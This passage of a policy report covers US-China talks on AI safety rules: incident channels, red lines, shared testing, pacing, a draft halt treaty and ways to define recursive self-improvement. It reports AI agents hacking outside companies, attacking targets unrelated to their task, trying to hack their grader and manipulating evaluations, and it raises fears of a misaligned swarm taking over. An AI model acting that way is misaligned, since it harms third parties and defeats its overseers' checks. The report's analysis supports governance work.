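# Shared US-China AI safety rules: laboratory inspections, limits on recursive self-improvement, and the comparison with nuclear arms control

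## Frontier AI and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Shared US-China AI safety rules would be commitments by the two governments on how companies and armed forces may build, test and use the most powerful AI systems, with a way for each government to check on the other. No such rules exist yet. In autumn 2026 the United States and China opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Company leaders, researchers and former officials have called for more, including inspections inside AI laboratories and limits on using AI to build better AI. They usually cite nuclear arms control as the precedent.

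### The technology in brief

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is a company or institute that builds such models. American examples include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly having the model predict text or attempt a task, scoring the result, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the next score. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions, without changing the weights.

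Both take compute, meaning arithmetic on specialised chips, which engineers count in single operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference at about two operations per weight for every token the model reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

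6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 17 days to perform 6 × 10^24 operations, and frontier training runs are larger than that. Training at this scale requires a data centre, a large power supply and chips that very few firms can make. This is why many proposals for rules start with the hardware, and why Washington restricts which chips China can buy. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could purchase under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

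Once the model in this example had handled 30 trillion tokens for its users, inference would have used as much compute as training. A rule that counted only training would leave out much of what the chips do, including any work AI agents do on the next model. Training and inference also overlap, since laboratories now train models partly on the models' own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference.

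Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify these open-weight models, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one faster. The fear is that people would have less time in each round to test a system before it was used to help build its successor.

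### From Lima to New York

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, did not define human control, and included no way to check compliance. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks, but they did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

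The subject returned under President Donald Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts how, that summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes open-weight models to developers around the world. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open-source Chinese model instead. The episode suggests that the two countries' AI programmes are not sealed off from each other, since a Chinese model helped an American company contain an attack by American models.

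By early September, Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Their talks produced a proposal for a notification system covering AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) described the proposal the next day in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

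A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the September talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, but not under that mechanism. The September talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and a new trade council, and the spokesperson said the follow-up work would take place under the same mechanism. Arms control negotiations usually have their own delegations and calendar, but the AI talks share both with trade for now, so a tariff dispute could presumably interrupt them too.

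On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. On 24 September, with Xi already in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and spoke of keeping AI under human control. In Roytburg's reading, the administration's public posture that week did not match its private diplomacy, and the documents that followed support this reading.

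### One agreement, two texts

There is no jointly signed document on AI from the Washington summit, but each government published its own summary. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on 26 September with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items and takes up three sentences. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese item beside the American passage on the dialogue and the channel, and the two match almost clause for clause.

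| Point | The White House, 25 September | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
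| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names is the most likely to mislead. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. In the American documents of autumn 2026, "super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI, adopted after Trump wrote on social media that he disliked the older term. Both texts therefore describe a dialogue about AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text never uses it. The governments described this small point of vocabulary differently within a day of agreeing on it, which is a reason to be careful with either side's summary of larger points.

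An October meeting would have fit the American wording on the date but not the Chinese wording. The difference is minor, but it suggests that nobody reconciled the two drafts.

### What would count as an incident

Neither text defines an incident. The American proposal of 20 September concerned incidents that threaten national security, but the published wording dropped that condition without replacing it. Read literally, the published wording covers both a faked video of a politician and a model that escapes its developer's control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notice each side would give.

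The Hugging Face attack shows how much the September texts leave open. That summer, an American company's models broke into a company that serves developers in many countries, including China. Even if the channel had existed then, the texts do not specify whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, or how soon. They also do not specify whether the message would have had to name the model or explain how it got in, which might help someone repeat the attack. They do not name the offices that would send and receive the message, and they set no consequence for failing to report.

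In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed only to have a channel for AI. Some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow was more detailed. Its memorandum and annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader.

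Chinese negotiators appear to have seen the gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in early October that a person involved on the Chinese side blamed a lack of time and expected the November round to take up the specifics. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") sets out what that would involve. The two sides would first have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do when a party fails to report. A third item, bringing more countries into the discussion, is more a diplomatic aim than a technical one. Yuyuan Tantian also makes the practical argument that reporting builds a record of past cases, without which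 nobody can learn how such failures develop.

The omissions do not matter much for a voluntary call in a crisis, since two officials with each other's numbers can manage without a definition. They start to matter when one government wants to rely on the other's silence. If Beijing hears nothing from Washington for six months, that could mean that nothing happened, or that American officials did not regard what happened as an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs in the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable. The summit also produced a promise of a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

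### Shenzhen

Expectations for the next leaders' summit, in Shenzhen, were mixed. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce. He called the matter "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

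Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the three public accounts of what they said about AI differ. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he also said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

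The account of the military understanding comes from a television interview Bessent gave on 20 November, after his return. He worded it in more than one way, saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would require a person in the loop for software that reroutes supply convoys, while the second would not, and would leave room for dispute over which actions are major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but arguably does not control it.

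The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima statement, but there is less evidence for it. The White House included the 2024 commitment in its written account of the meeting. The only source so far for the 2026 understanding is one American official. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with that official's account but does not confirm it. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

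There is no confirmation that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Rubio's technical conversations may have been that round, preparation for it, or something less formal. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion column in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), still listed the next session for that month. Neither government has made public a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline or a named contact point. The leaders are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

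### From notification to limits

At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the last step, alerts, because an alert channel doesn't require either government to give anything up or let inspectors in. The channel depends entirely on the sender's candour, a problem that verification was supposed to address in Amodei's plan.

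Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system. Bessent's exchange of best practices also concerns this subject, but a government can learn about another's testing methods without adopting any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone beyond testing and asked for verification and a coordinated pace of frontier AI development.

Limits and inspections require a different kind of commitment. To set a limit, the two governments need a threshold that both can recognise when someone crosses it, whether that is a quantity of compute, a dangerous capability or a type of research. Inspections require named sites and a list of what inspectors may see there. What the governments published in September about the dialogue and the channel doesn't define a threshold or name any sites to inspect.

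## What shared rules could contain

Proposals for joint US-China rules on AI fall into five kinds, listed here roughly from least to most demanding for the two governments. Notification rules require one government to tell the other when something goes wrong. A red line bans an act or a capability outright. Common tests and standards require developers in both countries to check their models in the same way. Pacing slows the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. A halt stops the training of more capable models, for decades if necessary. "Guardrails" could mean any of these except a halt, so it helps to ask what triggers a rule and how anyone would know whether a government was complying.

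| Kind of rule | Duty | Trigger | Evidence of compliance | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the other government about an incident | An incident that fits an agreed definition | The reports themselves; a victim's records can expose a missing one | Secrecy about its own failures |
| Red line | Never do a named act | None, since the ban always applies | Published doctrine and official statements; seldom direct proof | A military or intelligence option |
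| Common tests and standards | Run agreed tests and act on the results | A stage of development, such as release | Test records that an outsider can check or repeat | Freedom to choose its own tests, and some detail about its models |
| Pacing | Slow or suspend named development steps | Warning signs that capabilities are outrunning safeguards | Signs that the steps really stopped at every laboratory covered | Speed, and for the leader perhaps part of its lead |
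| Halt | Train nothing above a fixed size | The agreement's entry into force | A full account of large chip clusters and their use | New frontier models |

Actual agreements would probably mix these. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Those four topics combine notification with common standards, and none limits development.

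### Notification

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is the weakest form of notification rule. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. She argues that the channel is not arms control because it neither limits AI development nor includes enforcement.

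Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have convened a dialogue on AI and national security. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises recommendations that two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published shortly before the September talks. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A caller could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, without handing over technical secrets.

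A hotline only helps if someone answers it, however. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States, although the two militaries already had a crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials avoid talking to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Jiang's scenario could be over in minutes. A hotline for it would need a duty officer on each side with standing permission to answer and to say a few agreed things before the leadership has met, and granting that permission would be a bigger concession for Beijing than setting up the line.

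### Red lines

Sisson and Jiang also propose bans. Under Sisson's rule, only humans could initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These bans are narrower than they may sound. An officer could order an AI-enabled attack on a nuclear command network without breaking Sisson's rule, which bars only the software from starting one. Each side would give up AI-initiated attacks on those targets but keep the weapons and the software.

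Compliance is hard to verify from outside, because an intrusion looks much the same to its victim whether an officer or a program started it. The evidence would mostly be doctrine, training manuals and official assurances. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

A 2015 US-China pledge failed for a similar reason. The two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A red line on AI would be more likely to work if it named an observable act, though few acts involving nuclear command systems are observable.

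A small survey offers some evidence about which red lines are worth trying first. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats and the risks from non-state actors. Thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals are weak evidence about either government, but Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese institution, similarly sees preventing misuse by non-state actors as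 the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

The two governments could ban helping terrorists make a pathogen without giving up much that they want to keep. Their laboratories would still have to test whether a model can give such help.

### Common tests and standards

A common standard would specify what a developer must measure, when, and which results require it to hold the model back. For biological weapons, for example, AI developers in both countries might test each new model on the same set of laboratory problems and agree on a score above which a model needs extra safeguards. Each side would give up the freedom to choose an easier test and might reveal what its models can do, which is commercially and militarily sensitive.

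Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an agenda for the talks that would have to come before such a standard. The think tank published it ahead of the September dialogue, with five deliverables:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, narrow at first, that would require steps to slow development in future;
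- a working group where officials, scientists, companies and safety groups compare how each country uses testing and restrictions;
- a joint declaration that research on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and on controlling models is a public good that both countries should publish;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi.

Despite its title, the agenda does not propose any particular speed limit. Most of it concerns vocabulary, testing and shared research.

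Some of the agenda also comes from the Chinese side. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had asked for a distinction between a genuine security threat and "merely technological competition", and the Center for American Progress adopted this as its starting point. Its working group would also explore a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. CCTV also set a second condition, that Washington first apply any rules to its own companies, with third-party audits. According to the agenda, the United States already mostly meets this condition, partly because an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But a single state's audit requirement that starts in 2028 does little to meet a demand made in 2026. The agenda also describes the federal government's system for vetting frontier models as secret,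 de facto licensing, and Washington can hardly offer Beijing a common standard based on tests it will not publish.

Sharing alignment research would require less of either side. The Center for American Progress argues that better control techniques give no country a lasting competitive advantage, while a country that withholds them raises the chance that someone else builds an uncontrollable model. American publication might help even if China did not reciprocate, since Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models that people use worldwide. Most of the other proposals here depend on the other side's restraint. However, outsiders could only partly verify compliance, because they would not know what research a laboratory had withheld.

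By the end of the Washington summit, only two of the five deliverables, the channel and a date for further talks, existed in outline. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Each government would need people to do that work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

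### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but their letter did not specify a method. Two proposals published in September suggest how this might work. One describes a trigger, and the other sets out who would have to cooperate.

The trigger comes from Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments should negotiate when to brake and leave the general speed of development alone. They would agree in advance on warning signs. When these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before any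 model reached it. The possible signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual jumps in computing use;
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

The strength of this design is that neither government has to accept slower AI development until something happens that worries both. Some warning signs are much easier than others for a rival to see. A jump in computing may show up in chip purchases or electricity use, while an attempt to fool an evaluation appears only in a laboratory's own records. Some signs also need a shared unit of measurement. If an American laboratory counts the experiments that AI agents run without supervision and a Chinese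 one counts lines of code, their figures for "AI doing AI research" will not be comparable, and each government can claim that the other has passed the threshold.

Pacing by warning signs also gives laboratories a reason not to look for them. A laboratory that looks hard for signs of manipulation will find more than one that barely looks, so it would have to slow down first. Fixing this would require compulsory tests common to all laboratories. Wagman does not expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice.

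In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

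The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
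3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if well spent on alignment. The three steps do not specify which capability or rate of progress should trigger a slowdown, or how long it should last. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, alongside risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The same essay rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable",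 and proposes coordinating with China while continuing export controls on chips.

Under that pairing, American and Chinese companies would both give up some speed, but Chinese companies would still be unable to buy the best chips. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see ambitious deal proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise, and an offer on these terms would do little to ease that suspicion.

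Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to the plan because it lets the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to the plan, but a rule for the whole industry needs more than the industry's consent. The objection is strongest against the plan's first two steps. It is weaker against a treaty with China, which governments would negotiate, though they might well rely on the companies for technical advice.

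Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, focuses on what Amodei's essay says about China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard asks what the American companies are ahead in. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other has more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. People who measure the lead differently will therefore reach different conclusions about how much democracies can slow down.

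### A halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives rough estimates of how soon other developers would catch up during a pause. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the stop elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On those 2025 figures, American companies could not gain Amodei's extra year or two by pausing alone, but a deal with China could provide it.

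Scher and colleagues want far longer, potentially decades. They argue that nobody knows how to align an AI much more capable than humans, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping until somebody does. Their draft regulates training by the number of operations it takes:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers may train without asking anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must submit their code, data and a compute estimate beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
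- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the ceiling on further training is 10^23.

At 6 × 10^24 operations, the 100-billion-weight model described earlier would be far over the limit. So would several real models that predate the draft, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The draft deliberately sets the limit below the frontier as a buffer against better algorithms. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today would take 10^24 in two years. For this reason, the draft also restricts some AI research.

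To keep secret training small, the draft allows no unmonitored cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed a run of 10^22 operations takes about a week and one of 10^24 takes

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

Real clusters run below their rated speed, so the wait would be longer. Larger clusters would have to move into declared facilities within 120 days, where monitors would check what the chips were doing. If a government expelled the monitors, it would still have the chips, and ten thousand of them, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would pass 10^24 operations in about three days.

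Two institutions would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. A Coalition Technical Body would handle the daily work, with a director-general whom the council appoints. In an emergency, the director-general could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. This gives both governments the control they would probably insist on, but also lets either one block tighter rules.

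The draft automatically counts unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids having to prove what the developer intended, the problem that sank the 2015 cyber pledge. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities, surrendering the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse.

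A more serious problem is that the draft restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues stressed that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development, because after that governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. If Amodei is right that AI's work on its own successors was the main driver of progress by summer 2026, such a model may already exist. If so, a halt negotiated now would need stricter rules than those in the draft.

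### One attack under five rules

Suppose a US or Chinese laboratory learns that an unreleased model broke into outside computers during an internal test, and that some of those computers are in the other country. The attack is over and nobody is hurt. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. No agreement between governments determined when they could restart.

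Under a binding notification rule, the laboratory would tell its government, which would call the other government and explain that the attack was an accident. This works only if domestic law requires the laboratory to report, because otherwise its government may never learn of the attack. The foreign victims' records provide a check, since they might reveal an attack that nobody reported. The rule would still let the laboratory resume training that afternoon. Under a voluntary arrangement of the kind Lonergan describes, the government could also decide not to call.

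The red lines that Sisson and Jiang propose would matter only if the model had hit a protected target, such as a nuclear command network rather than a software company. An intrusion into such a network would break Sisson's rule because no human had initiated it, even though no official wanted the attack. The laboratory would have to shut the model down. Its government would have to convince the other that the attack came from a private company's test, probably by sharing records that it would rather keep secret. A workable red line would therefore have to oblige governments to prevent such acts by companies as well as to refrain from them.

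The requirements of a common standard would depend on when its tests apply. Many proposals concern testing before release, but this model was never released. A standard that applied only at release would let the laboratory keep using the model internally. If the standard applied from the first internal use, the laboratory would have to contain the model, repeat the agreed tests and hold the model back until it passed. The laboratory's government would pass on the results. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to do something similar voluntarily in September, by giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and taking their questions.

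Under pacing, the attack would probably count as a warning sign. The laboratory would suspend the agreed steps, which might include further training of the model and its use in building a successor, until outside evaluators confirmed that the safeguards had caught up. The government would have to enforce the suspension, and the two countries would need to agree in advance which laboratories it covers. A laboratory that has to stop alone after reporting an attack would fall behind its rivals, which gives it a reason not to report the next one. Requiring every laboratory in both countries to stop would remove that disadvantage, but an attack reported in California would then halt work in Hangzhou, and the Chinese government may wonder whether the attack was real.

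Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if the laboratory trained the model after the agreement took effect, with more than 10^24 operations and no exemption, the training was illegal even before the model attacked anyone. The government would have to report the run to the technical body and stop it if it was still going. An older model could lawfully exist, and the laboratory might want to retrain it to remove the behaviour. For a model with 100 billion weights, the ceiling of 10^23 operations allows about 170 billion tokens of further training, under 2% of the amount used in the original training. Many repairs would fit within that limit, subject to the inspectors' approval. A larger repair would need an exemption from the technical body, and either Washington or Beijing could veto it.

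## What a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit

For years, AI companies have used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to filter training data, and hardly anyone proposes to ban that. In the extreme case, a future system might build its own successor, which would build the next one, with nobody following what was happening. A loose definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers both, as Amodei points out in a passage of the November essay that *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes at length. Amodei calls only the extreme case "full RSI", thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future, and asks for "a principled way to draw a line" between it and everyday uses.

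Existing proposals define the prohibited research by what a model can do, whether people take part in the research, how soon a new model may join it, how much compute it uses, or what subject it covers. Some routine laboratory work would be illegal under some of these definitions but not others.

### Five ways to word the rule

**Capability.** The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI must not "be able to" improve itself or make copies of itself unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". It counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the statement in Beijing in March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners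 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

Because the statement uses the words "be able to", a model that could build its successor unaided would cross the red line even if nobody ever asked it to. A developer might reply that denying the model access to a large computing cluster is enough, since it then can't train anything. The statement doesn't settle this, but it puts the burden of proof on developers. A later IDAIS statement from Venice, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asks developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines.

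**Activity.** Amodei describes full RSI as a chain of models building their successors "all without any human intervention and understanding". A ban on that activity would be the narrowest of the five because it would allow any research in which people still play a real part. Deciding which part they must play is difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs. A company could hand all the engineering to AI and still have people choose the experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. A regulator would need those figures to enforce a ban on unattended research, but would still have to choose the level at which research counts as unattended.

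A waiting period restricts how soon a company can use its newest model for AI research, but not how much of that research older models can do. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" until the period ended.

**Resources.** Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The cap covers all work with "any positive capabilities effects", including experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training, and the inference that supports these. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to about 20% and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. The cap applies to experiments run by people as well as those run by AI. Capping only AI-run experiments would be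 closer to a ban on self-improvement, but a company could get around it by having an employee start each experiment.

Rules can also require companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on particular uses. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside users and at least 25% on safety work that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else.

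The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, restricts research as well as training. It would prohibit research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability", whether people or machines do it. Otherwise, better algorithms would make the draft's limit on training steadily less effective.

A ban by subject is the only one of the five that would cover a discovery made with little compute. Someone could find a better training method on a single chip, perhaps without using AI at all. Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted, but an official would still have to judge where a line of research leads, sometimes before the researcher knows. The clause about verifiability is easier to apply and would presumably cover a method for spreading one large training run across many small, hidden clusters.

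### Fourteen days or ninety

The waiting period is the only one of these ideas that a frontier laboratory has said it will apply to itself. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work at once, and that Amodei presents the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

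Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company would extend it if its safeguards were not ready. In the meantime, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

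To estimate how much a wait slows self-improvement, suppose that each round takes 60 days and that the loop stops while the new model waits.

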